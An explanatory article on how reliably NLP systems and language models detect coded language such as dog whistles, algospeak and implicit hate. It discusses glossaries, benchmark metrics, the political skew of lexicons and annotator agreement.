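# Machine detection of coded and deniable language: how reliable it is and whether its errors are politically uneven

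## What coded language is and what a detector has to decide

Coded language is wording that means one thing to most people who hear it and something more to a smaller group who know the code. Politicians, extremists, activists, religious believers and restaurant reviewers use it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that works on text, try to build systems that detect it, largely because the automatic filters on social media miss so much of it. A political code loses most of its use once the speaker can no longer plausibly deny the coded meaning, which makes detecting it awkward in a way that detecting spam is not.

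*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" as its model case. Most people, the out-group, take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly and hear a complaint about a well-travelled upper class. A smaller in-group knows the word as an old label for Jews and hears the covert meaning, an attack on them. The speaker has deniability because they can credibly answer any objection by saying that the sentence never mentions Jews.

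The sentence condenses a real one by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*, Hawley (2019) used "cosmopolitan" a dozen times to describe a class that lives in America but whose "primary loyalty is to the global community". He also quoted four academics, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on educating students for "world citizenship". The Times of Israel's *Senator's speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?* quotes the columnist Paul Krugman telling any Jewish reader untroubled by the word to "read some history". The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, found "nothing outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech, but said that "cosmopolitan elites" and "money changing on Wall Street" had a history of being used to demean Jews, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *ADL criticizes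 Missouri senator for speech*. Hawley replied that the "liberal language police" had lost their minds and, according to the Kansas City Jewish Chronicle's *Is it anti-Semitism?*, claimed to be using the word as Nussbaum does.

That reply doesn't settle what Hawley meant, because a senator would give it whether he meant only Nussbaum's sense of the word or something more. Whether the word has an antisemitic second meaning, whether Hawley intended it, and what anyone should have done about the speech are separate questions. The League answered the first but not the second.

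### Dog whistles and their neighbours

The critics read "cosmopolitan" as a dog whistle, an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most hearers and a second meaning, or a signal of identity, for a smaller group. Three other kinds of indirect wording often appear in the same studies.

A euphemism is a milder or substitute expression for something taboo, offensive or banned. One example is "passed away", which doesn't conceal that someone has died.

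Algospeak is altered spelling, substitute words or emoji that people use to get past automated moderation. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "coc@!ne" and of a creator who wrote "porn star" as three emoji on TikTok, where a search for the term returns no results. Human readers understand "coc@!ne" at a glance, and the writer means to hide it only from the software.

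Implicit hate speech is hostility to a group expressed without slurs or open statements of it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a sentence claiming that a person's worth is directly correlated with the melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no rude words and doesn't name a race, but any adult can understand it without knowing a code.

Kinds of coded language overlap. In some French online circles, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, which makes it a dog whistle, a way to evade filters and often an expression of hate. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, interpreted a message saying that something cost no more than "teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison. A French speaker who had never seen the code would probably make the same mistake.

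A dog whistle does not have to be hostile. In the 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "power, wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. *Currents of Innuendo Converge on an American Path to Political Hate* (Mendoza-Denton, 2023) describes an experiment in which 89 percent of Pentecostals recognised the phrase as coming from a well-known hymn, compared with 9 percent of a more general sample. Nearly everyone else heard only slightly florid praise. Michael Gerson, the evangelical speechwriter behind the address, rejected the idea of a secret message: "These aren't code words. They are our culture." His objection to the word "code" is fair, because an allusion can split an audience without anyone trying to hide anything. But the phrase still fits the definition above, which depends on who recognises it and not on the speaker's motive. Mendelsohn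 and colleagues list it as a non-hateful dog whistle that signals evangelical identity.

### Codes that mark the speaker and codes that change the message

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready divide dog whistles by what the in-group learns from them. A Type I dog whistle reveals something about the speaker to the in-group without changing the message. A Type II dog whistle also changes what the message implies. "Wonder-working power" behaves as Type I because a Pentecostal and an atheist would agree on what Bush was claiming about Americans, but only the Pentecostal would learn something about Bush. "Cosmopolitan" is Type II because the in-group hears an accusation against different people than other listeners do.

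Mendelsohn and colleagues subdivided both types when sorting their glossary of 340 entries. Type I includes symbols and emoji, names that group members use for themselves, and references that only people who share a culture would understand. Type II covers policies ("law and order"), professed values, in-jokes and substitutes for the name of a group. Some substitutes rely on a stereotype, such as "inner city", while others are arbitrary, such as the technology brands ("Skype", "Yahoo") that white supremacists on the forum 4chan used in place of slurs. A person's name can also stand for a whole group, as "George Soros" does for Jews.

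The scheme works the same way for codes on the left. The number 161 stands for AFA, "Anti-Fascist Action", by the letters' positions in the alphabet. Firoozfar and colleagues found it in the posts they studied, and in a profile it would most naturally be a Type I badge.

The difference matters a good deal for a detector. When a Type II code replaces the name of a group, one can check a suspected reading by putting the covert meaning in place of the word and seeing whether the sentence becomes an attack. Type I codes offer nothing to substitute. One glossary example reads "together, we will win", followed by a row of hearts in the colours of the women's suffrage movement, which the glossary records as a transphobic signal. The sentence attacks nobody on either reading. A system could report only a guess about the writer's allegiance, which is closer to profiling a person than to reading a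 text.

### Five decisions, often run together

People talk about "detecting" coded language as if it were one job. A system may face at least five questions:

- Is there a code in this text?
- Which words carry it?
- What does it mean to the in-group?
- Did the author intend that meaning?
- Should anyone do anything about it?

A system can identify a coded term but miss its meaning, or the reverse. In a small trial, Mendelsohn and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 five real messages and scored the term and the meaning separately. GPT-4 got both right for Hawley's "cosmopolitan elite" and for a politician's remark about "inner cities". For a post with the hashtag #IStandWithJKRowling, it explained the reference to transgender issues but picked the wrong words as the code. For the hearts, it picked the right symbols but explained only the link to women's suffrage. It got both wrong for "Did you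 see Kyle?", in which "see Kyle" imitates the Nazi "Sieg Heil". Its answer suggested a possible link to white supremacy but based it on an irrelevant hand sign.

A trial with five messages and a 2023 model proves little about current systems. The prompt also told GPT-4 to identify "the dogwhistle" in each message, which assumed there was one, so the trial could not test whether the model would find codes in innocent text. The Hawley excerpt joined three widely separated sentences from his speech and left out the passage on Nussbaum, on which his denial rests.

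Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately separate identifying indirect expression from judging its intent or harm. Two annotators (people who label texts for training or testing a system) marked 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, first for whether a post contained any indirect expression, then for the exact words, and then for the mechanism, such as respelling, sound-alikes or emoji. They did not label intent or harm, because knowing how someone has hidden a meaning does not reveal why. A drug dealer and a vulnerable person discussing something painful can use the same trick. The researchers therefore recommend using the output as a first screen, with other models or human reviewers judging purpose and harm, and warn against using it as an automatic moderation rule.

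### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 posts, of which 100 contain a code. The counts here are invented for illustration.

| | Really coded | Really ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of coded posts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are coded, here 80 of 278, or 29 percent. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary posts that the detector flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2 percent. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)), which is 0.42 here. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall alone cannot produce a good F1.

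In this example, the base rate, or the share of all posts that are coded, is 1 percent. At that rate, a detector with a false positive rate of 2 percent is wrong about seven of every ten posts it flags. On a test set that is half coded and half ordinary, the same detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, rises to 98 percent. Accuracy is even more misleading. In the original example, a program that flagged nothing would classify 99 percent of posts correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for the detector.

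Many published test sets have base rates of coded language that are far from realistic. Of the posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected, 44.8 percent contained an indirect expression, partly because the researchers searched for likely terms. On that set, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.839 for detecting whether a post contained coded language and 0.662 for identifying the coded words. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 showed a similar gap. The two measures are only roughly comparable, since the first averages the scores for coded and uncoded posts.

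Precision also tends to fall as recall rises. When the researchers added a description of eleven encoding mechanisms to the prompt, GPT-5.4's recall on the exact words rose from 48 to 62 percent, while its precision fell from 79 to 71 percent. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded phrases in Chinese online reviews, found a similar trade-off across models. Gemini-2.5-Flash detected the most coded reviews, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. Choosing the best detector therefore requires deciding whether false alarms or missed coded language are worse.

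### Why ordinary toxicity filters missed the codes

For most of the past decade, Perspective API was the standard automatic measure of abusive text. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it as a free service in 2017. It gives a comment scores between 0 and 1, each estimating how likely a reader is to see the comment as, for instance, toxic or an attack on someone's identity.

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how Perspective API, a toxicity detector, handled dog whistles. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. Each template has a gap for the name of a group, as in "Never trust a single word said by a ___". They filled the gaps with plain group names ("Jew", "transgender"), slurs or dog whistles ("globalist", "welfare queen"), which produced 7,665 sentences. On average, the versions with dog whistles scored lower than the others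 on toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack, and this held for racism, antisemitism and transphobia.

Surprisingly, sentences with slurs scored lower for toxicity on average than the same sentences with plain group names. The difference was largest for antisemitic slurs, although the N-word almost always raised the score. The researchers suggest that Perspective did not recognise many slurs as referring to a group. If so, much of its apparent sensitivity to hatred was a reaction to the names of minorities.

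The low scores may have been partly right, because Perspective estimated how a reader would perceive a comment, and most readers of a sentence abusing "globalists" belong to the out-group. The filter may just have been the wrong instrument for finding a meaning that most readers miss. The test also measured only one direction of error, since it included no innocent uses of the same words. Its templates are openly abusive, which makes them easier to flag than a politician's dog whistle, which usually sits in a sentence with nothing rude in it.

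Perspective's design explains part of its failure. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that it scored short texts in isolation, without the information about the speaker, the target or the conversation that codes depend on. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues used tests from 2024 to measure how well services detect implicit hate, a wider category than coded language. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate and harmless statements, Perspective missed 75.4 percent of the hateful examples and wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. Google's separate moderation service missed 35.5 percent but wrongly flagged 39.1 percent.

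Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Even before the closure, nobody could be sure of reproducing the 2023 scores, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which rescoring a well-known benchmark with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. They have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so researchers will still be able to study the tool after it closes.

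Its possible successors have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy along with the text, so an operator could tell them to look for codes, but the results would then depend on which expressions the policy's writer knows and chooses to count as codes.

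## Making a list of codes, and whose codes get on it

A detector that looks for known codes needs a lexicon, a list of coded expressions with their covert meanings. People who use the codes have good reason not to explain them to researchers, because doing so makes the codes less effective. Lexicon compilers therefore work without their help, relying mostly on what other outsiders have written.

Scholars document codes thoroughly but tend to study only a handful. Journalists collect phrases from recent campaigns and publish guides to the slang of hateful forums. Advocacy groups compile glossaries of language hostile to the people they represent. Volunteer-edited wikis list many terms, including internet slang that scholars are slow to study, but their standards of evidence vary. A language model can produce a list in seconds, but it has learned from the same articles, glossaries and wikis.

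### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

For their glossary, Mendelsohn and colleagues drew on scholarship, media coverage, blogs and wikis. Three pages of RationalWiki, a volunteer-run site that criticises pseudoscience and far-right politics, were especially productive: "Alt-right glossary", "Code word" and "TERF glossary". (TERF, for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist", is a mostly hostile label for feminists who do not count trans women as women.)

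The 340 entries are all in English and mostly American. With spelling variants, inflections and close relatives, they cover more than 1,000 surface forms. Each entry has labels for its type, in the scheme described earlier, its register, and its persona, which is the identity that the expression signals to the in-group. In register, 193 entries are formal or offline, the kind of phrase a mainstream politician might use, and 147 are informal or online. Racist, transphobic and antisemitic codes have more than 70 entries each. Every entry has an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example, with details of the speaker and setting.

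A glossary entry depends heavily on its linked source, which may be one opponent's opinion. The entry for "sex-based rights" gives the covert meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights". Its explanation comes from a blog post by a critic of the phrase, who compares it to "family values" and calls it a slippery code word. Its example is a 2020 tweet in which J.K. Rowling accuses "so-called leftists" of demanding that women give up such rights. The tweet doesn't mention transgender people, which fits the critic's reading. But Rowling has never hidden her views about them, so it is unclear what the phrase would let her deny, and her supporters would say it plainly describes what she is defending. The critic may still be right about other speakers.

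Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They belong to the out-group for nearly all the entries, describe their relationship with many of the communities as adversarial, and could not get members of those communities to check the meanings. They also had to classify every term as either a code or not, although some codes have a much larger in-group or a more settled meaning than others.

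### Counting the terms in Congress

To demonstrate the glossary, the researchers searched for its racial terms in speeches from the US Congressional Record between 1920 and 2020. The share of speeches containing one began to rise after 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. It kept rising into the 1990s and has fluctuated at a high level since. The timing matches the usual account of the Southern Strategy, the Republican effort to win white Southern voters with indirect appeals once open racism had become unacceptable.

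The researchers also tracked the speakers' ideology with DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on their votes. The average score of speakers who said "property rights" became more conservative from the 1960s, while the average for "welfare reform" did not shift until the 1990s.

Use of the name "Willie Horton" shifted the other way. Horton was a Black prisoner who committed a rape while on furlough from a murder sentence, and a television advertisement used his case to help George H. W. Bush in the 1988 presidential election. The members of Congress who named him that year were extremely conservative. Critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist, and later speakers who mentioned Horton were, on average, much more liberal. Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name had stopped working as a dog whistle. Presumably many of the later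 speakers were citing it as an example of one.

The search matched words regardless of meaning, so a senator condemning the Horton advertisement counted the same as one exploiting it. A count like this can show that a phrase became more common and which politicians said it, but not how often they meant it as a code. For example, "welfare reform" was also the everyday name for a law that Congress passed in 1996, and members could hardly debate the law without using the phrase.

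The shift in speakers may also reflect the parties sorting themselves by ideology over the same decades, since any phrase that Republicans favoured would have tended to move towards more conservative speakers. Hindsight may also have affected the list. A racial code that died out in the 1930s is unlikely to appear in modern writing about dog whistles, and leaving it out would make coded language look rarer in the early decades than it was. The researchers call the search naive and make no new historical claim from it. Running the same count on phrases not suspected of being coded would have shown how much of the pattern was specific to dog whistles.

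### Ordinary words and borrowed words

Word matching does worst on terms whose innocent uses far outnumber the coded ones. The glossary includes "the Federal Reserve" and "bankers", which antisemites use to refer to Jews, but its compilers warn that neither term is antisemitic in its main use. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) lists "Wall Street", "high finance" and even "East coast" as antisemitic codes, but cautions that one such term is typically not enough to label a text antisemitic. "Globalist" can even be a compliment. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a Hyatt hotel's message that uses the word to welcome its club members.

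The American Jewish Committee (AJC), an advocacy organisation, handles such terms sensibly. Its *Translate Hate* (2024) heads some explanations "Why it's antisemitic" and others "When it's antisemitic". The entry for triple parentheses around a Jewish person's name uses "why", and the entries for "cabal" and "globalist" use "when". A detector has to read the surrounding text to apply a "when" entry.

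AJC doesn't apply the idea evenly. In its "when" entry for the slogan "From the River to the Sea", AJC lists signs of antisemitic use, such as symbols of Hamas or calls to exclude Jews, and accepts that some people who chant it mean no harm. For "Globalize the Intifada", AJC also accepts that speakers may intend different things, but holds that the effect on Jews is the same regardless. A system built on both entries would need evidence from the context to flag the first slogan as antisemitic, but would flag the second without it.

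Some codes began as ordinary words used by the people they now target. "Goy" is a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites have adopted as an in-group signal. "Baby mama" comes from African American English and appears in the glossary as a racist dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that a detector that treats either term as suspicious could flag Jewish or Black speakers for talking normally. Listing a longer phrase reduces that risk. AJC's entry is for "The Goyim Know", a catchphrase that mocks Jews by impersonating them, and few people would write it innocently. However, this leaves other hostile uses of "goyim" unlisted.

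### Asking GPT-3 for a list

Because a manual search can never be complete, Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to list dog whistles. Each prompt gave one of five published definitions and then asked for examples. The request had 51 versions. Some asked for dog whistles in general, some for those aimed at a particular group, and some for those used by a particular group.

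Across all its answers, GPT-3 produced 153 of the glossary's 340 entries, or 45 percent. It found 69.4 percent of the formal terms but only 12.9 percent of the online ones, and the triple parentheses were the only symbol it listed. Among formal terms, it found all the Islamophobic ones but only 44.8 percent of the transphobic ones. The researchers checked the terms that came up most often and found that, on average, about two thirds were dog whistles. The share ranged from 91.3 percent for general requests to 50 percent for requests for transphobic codes. Typical errors were open statements of a conspiracy theory and phrases such as "I'm not racist but", which may accompany a dog whistle without being one.

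GPT-3 is long out of date, and these figures don't measure what current models can list. Testing a newer model would still leave a problem, because the test scored one list against another when both probably drew on the same public writing. A model that lists "law and order" may only be repeating articles that call it a dog whistle, as Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 also produced terms that the glossary lacked, including "Second Amendment rights" and the names of Hamas and Hezbollah. The researchers thought these might have coded uses, but comparing them with the glossary could not show whether they did.

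Asking a model to list codes also understates how well it can explain a code it is given. When asked what each expression meant, GPT-3 explained 80.3 percent correctly at least once in twelve attempts. Later work has looked for candidate terms in the in-group's own writing. *IYKYK* (2025) builds on a method that picks out unusual words from extremists' conversations and has experts judge whether each one belongs to the group's vocabulary.

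### From 46 terms to 70

American University's Unmasking Antisemitism project began with a list from AJC, an advocacy group. According to the researchers' own account, The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, the pilot used 46 terms from AJC's glossary, some overt and some coded, to collect social media posts. Researchers trained in the history of antisemitism identified 24 more terms. One was "1488", which combines a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan with "Heil Hitler", H being the eighth letter of the alphabet. Another was "DOTR", for "Day of the Rope", a reference to a neo-Nazi novel.

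The project's software team worked from a shorter list. Kikkisetti et al. report that their colleagues took the 46 AJC terms, added "Cultural Marxism" from a Southern Poverty Law Center article, and cut the total to 16 to keep the work manageable, choosing terms that seemed likely to lead to new ones. The search returned 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms such as Telegram and GETTR. The team then dropped two terms from its analysis because each had fewer than five posts, including "cosmopolitan elite", the phrase from Hawley's speech. A code that suits a senator may be of little use on a forum where people can insult Jews directly, so a list that relies on such forums will tend to omit it.

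The software then looked for new expressions in similar contexts. To check a candidate missing from existing glossaries, the team searched for it on Google, once alone and once with "+ antisemitism", and read the first page of results. "FEMA camps" qualified as antisemitic by this test. The phrase comes from a conspiracy theory that the US emergency agency plans to imprison citizens to bring about a New World Order, which in many versions means rule by a Jewish elite. The test shows that someone has connected the phrase with antisemitism, but not that most people who use it make that connection. Adding "antisemitism" to the search also makes a link easier to find.

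*Unmasking Antisemitism, the AUUA App* (Kikkisetti and Japkowicz, 2025) describes a later version of the tool that takes its posts by default from /pol/, the politics board of 4chan. Users can supply their own data, but if they don't, the tool will find only the codes used on that one notoriously far-right forum.

### The League withdraws its glossary

The Anti-Defamation League's Glossary of Extremism and Hate was much larger, with more than 1,000 entries on left-wing and right-wing groups, movements and ideas. Researchers and journalists cited it widely. The League took all of it offline on September 30, 2025, which Jewish Insider's *ADL deletes Glossary of Extremism under pressure from conservatives* (2025) first reported.

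Charlie Kirk, founder of the conservative student organisation Turning Point USA, had been murdered earlier that month. Screenshots of the glossary's entry on the organisation then spread online. Donald Trump Jr. called its inclusion "disgraceful", and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, accused the League of calling anyone who disagreed with it a hate group. Elon Musk attacked the entry on "Christian Identity" and said the League "hates Christians". He was confusing Christianity with Christian Identity, which is a small extremist movement, as JTA's *ADL deletes ‘Glossary of Extremism and Hate’ amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025) explains.

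The League explained the withdrawal by saying that a growing number of entries had become outdated and that people had "intentionally misrepresented and misused" others. Fox News' *Turning Point USA spokesman says organization will continue to grow* noted that the League did not identify the outdated entries. The announcement came a day after Musk's attack, so political pressure almost certainly affected at least the timing.

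The critics had a better case on Turning Point than on Christian Identity, because the League's own explanation of its glossary supported reading the Turning Point entry as an accusation. The League wrote in the entry that the group attracted white nationalist members despite saying it rejected white nationalism. A spokesperson told Jewish Insider that Turning Point was not an extremist group and that a listing did not imply that it was. But in the glossary's introduction, which JTA quotes, the League wrote that inclusion meant it thought the views concerned "can be considered extreme".

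The League also has critics on the left, who object to its treating anti-Zionism as antisemitism. The Nexus Center for Antisemitism Research's *Counting Antisemitic Incidents* (2026) makes a related complaint, arguing that the League's annual audit rests on definitions that others do not share. After the withdrawal, FBI director Kash Patel announced that the bureau was ending its partnership with the League, according to The Media Line's *FBI Cuts Ties With ADL After Complaints Over Listing Kirk’s Group*. The League kept a longer page on Turning Point, with softer wording, and still publishes ADL's *Coded Hate*, a guide to innocent-looking phrases and symbols that extremists use. But anyone who had built a lexicon on the glossary could no longer find the source of those entries on the League's site. A dated copy of each definition would at least preserve the grounds for including a term.

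### Whose codes are missing

Of the 340 entries in the Mendelsohn glossary, 270 have one of four labels: racist (76), transphobic (73), antisemitic (73) or white supremacist (48). Three have the label "liberal" and two "anti-GMO", for opponents of genetically modified food. There is no label for Islamists, communists or antifascists.

These numbers don't divide neatly into left and right. The AJC entry that Kikkisetti and colleagues quote describes "cosmopolitan" and "elite" as words that have incited antisemites "across the political spectrum", and some of the feminists whose terms appear in the transphobic entries consider themselves left-wing. Even so, the glossary plainly contains many more codes from the American right than from any other group.

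One possible reason is that the far right uses more codes. People need a code when saying something openly would harm them, and open racism loses politicians votes and gets forum users banned. Much of the left's vocabulary consists of explicit demands, such as "Medicare for all". Online text also provides a little evidence. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, for extremist material. Of 30 suspected texts that Mattheis read closely, nine were right-wing extremist and one was left-wing extremist. The sample is tiny, and language models chose the texts, so the ratio partly reflects what those models classify as extremism.

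None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have removed such material to comply with official lists of terrorist organisations, which concentrate on jihadists. If so, Islamists who want to stay online have an unusually strong reason to write in code. That makes rare use a poor explanation for the lack of Islamist codes in the glossary, whose compilers searched English-language writing mostly about American politics. A language model trained on similar text might also miss these codes.

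The compilers' interests also affect which codes get listed. RationalWiki's contributors had written glossaries of terms used by the alt-right and by feminists they oppose, so those codes were easy to collect. Coverage can change quickly when a compiler's concerns change. AJC's list grew from 25 terms in 2019 to nearly 60 by November 2023, according to AJC (2023), which announced a batch of new entries weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7. They included "Globalize the Intifada" and "settler colonialist", which are both common in pro-Palestinian activism and had been in use for years before AJC listed them.

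Different compilers can produce lists with almost nothing in common. *MABPD* (2026) presents a system for detecting bias in news, along with a new lexicon of political epithets, coded terms and loaded phrases. The lexicon's estimated overlap with an existing dog whistle glossary is under 2 percent, partly because the two differ in scope. Only about 45 of the lexicon's entries are slurs, epithets or coded expressions aimed at groups of people, and the rest would not belong in a dog whistle glossary.

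The definition of a code also explains some of the gap. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses a list of phrases sorted by which side tends to say them, with 47 on the left and 51 on the right. The right-hand list includes "states rights", "family values" and "law and order", which all appear in the dog whistle literature too. The left-hand list includes "equity", "privilege" and "bodily autonomy", which researchers rarely call dog whistles. Conservatives often say that "equity" is a polite word for racial quotas. Like the blog post on "sex-based rights", this is an opponent's account of a hidden meaning. A fair compiler would require the same evidence in both cases that some group of hearers recognises the second meaning and that the speaker could deny it.

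Applying that standard evenly would add some codes from the left and remove some from the right. "From the River to the Sea" belongs on the list as much as "law and order" does, because some speakers use each to send a harsher message than others hear. The case for including "settler colonialist" is weaker because the term openly accuses Israel, and whether that accusation is antisemitic is a separate question from whether the words have a second meaning. "Welfare reform" is similarly doubtful when it only names a policy.

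A word that is more common among liberals is a code only if other liberals recognise it as a signal. If any clue to a person's politics counted as an identity signal, a lexicon could fill up with ordinary words from every political group. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models could guess people's politics partly from everyday words, even in discussions of cars and music.

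So the shortage of Islamist codes probably reflects where the compilers looked, while the shortage of left-wing codes is due partly to each of the three causes, though the list doesn't show how much each contributes. To separate the causes, a compiler would have to search each movement's own forums with equal effort and apply the same rule for including codes. Until then, a detector that relies on the list will miss the codes of groups the list leaves out, and may wrongly flag ordinary speech from groups it covers well. Only a test on real texts can measure how politically uneven those errors are.

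## Labelling examples when readers disagree

Testing a system on real texts requires labels to score it against, and for coded language people have to write those labels. Researchers may also train the system on annotators' labels. If the annotators missed a code, a system that also misses it will be scored as correct.

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes how toxic speech detectors are usually built. Researchers collect texts, often by searching for suspicious words, because harmful posts make up no more than about 3 percent of tweets. They write guidelines, have annotators label the texts, and train a model on the labelled texts. The annotators are often beginners. For *ImpliHateVid* (2025), a dataset of videos with implicit hate speech, a professor and a doctoral student labelled 50 videos as training material for four computer science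 students with no experience of the task. The students did the main labelling, using a codebook based on YouTube's hate speech policy.

Coded language is unusually hard to label. Most annotators, like most lexicon compilers, belong to the out-group and get no help from the in-group. The writer has also chosen words that allow an innocent reading, so even a careful annotator can miss the coded meaning.

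In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested how well ordinary readers recognise dog whistles. They showed 62 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, sentences from a set of 100, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 66.8 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Choosing from lists of seven options, they identified the term correctly 49.0 percent of the time and its meaning 47.3 percent of the time.

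According to Garg and colleagues, telling annotators who wrote a post can help them see that a rude-looking comment is harmless talk among friends, but it can also trigger their own prejudices.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers rarely have an independent way to check labels, so they check whether annotators agree with each other. The simplest measure is the share of texts that get the same label from both, but two people can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

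κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 posts. The counts are invented.

| | B: coded | B: ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coded | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: ordinary | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 80 of the 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each labels 30 percent of the posts "coded" and the rest "ordinary". If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on "coded" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of posts and on "ordinary" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

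A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.6 as substantial agreement and values above 0.8 as almost perfect. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

The correction for chance matters most when codes are rare. If A and B each mark five posts in 100 as coded but only two of those posts are the same, they agree on 94 percent of posts but kappa is 0.37. The effect was milder in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), for which two trained annotators judged whether posts concerned topics such as age or skin tone. They agreed more often about skin tone (93.4 percent of posts) than about age (90.6 percent), but kappa was lower for skin tone (0.725 compared with 0.812) because chance agreement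 was higher.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two people who have never heard of a code will agree that it isn't there.

### Is a disguised word easier to label than an attitude?

Firoozfar and colleagues' two annotators largely agreed on whether a TikTok or Bluesky post contained an indirect expression (kappa 0.852) and on which words carried it (0.886). Agreement is usually much lower in studies that ask about hostility or harm. The lowest figure comes from *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), in which 104 people rated the harm in invented posts about immigration, religion and gender. Each post could pass as a policy concern or a cultural remark but borrowed its framing from hostile movements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.111 among annotators who simply read and rated the posts.

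One explanation is that people find it easier to recognise a disguised word than to judge an attitude. Other studies offer some support. Annotators for *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* only had to recognise what a post was about, and their kappas ranged from 0.690 to 0.960 across six topics. Annotators for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) had to decide whether a text stigmatised mental illness. They agreed on 66 percent of items and scored 0.40 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

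But the studies differ in more than the question. Firoozfar and colleagues' annotators had each practised on 150 other posts. Munir and colleagues chose posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently, and they warn against treating their alpha as a measure of reliability.

The choice of annotators can matter as much as the task. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Under one set of guidelines, agreement between annotators (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of text, mostly because different people labelled different batches. In the stigma study, a newcomer found stigma in 66.7 percent of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent.

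Agreement also depends on the kind of code. Sound-alike spellings and similar substitutions were the most common device in Firoozfar and colleagues' data, appearing in 331 posts. Only 128 posts used an existing expression with a new conventional meaning, which is how most dog whistles work. Anyone can see an odd spelling, but "cosmopolitan" looks the same whether or not it is coded. The 0.852 is good evidence that two trained people can agree about algospeak, but much weaker evidence that they can agree about dog whistles.

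The explanation is probably right, but these comparisons can't show how much of the gap it accounts for. A fair test would be to ask the same annotators both questions about the same posts.

### When is a term a euphemism?

Whether a term is being used as a euphemism can be a matter of opinion. For *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected sentences containing terms that can be euphemisms, such as "between jobs". Five annotators, including graduate students in language processing, judged whether the marked term was euphemistic in each of 500 sentences. Pairs of annotators agreed 71.74 percent of the time on average, and alpha was 0.415.

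The annotators also wrote down what they thought each term meant, so the researchers could see where they disagreed. Sometimes they understood the sentence differently. When a Palestinian woman was called a "freedom fighter", three of four annotators took the term literally, while the fourth took it to mean someone who "uses violence to achieve political goals". In other cases they agreed on the meaning but chose different labels. All of them read "overweight" as "fat", but some thought it was a euphemism and others didn't.

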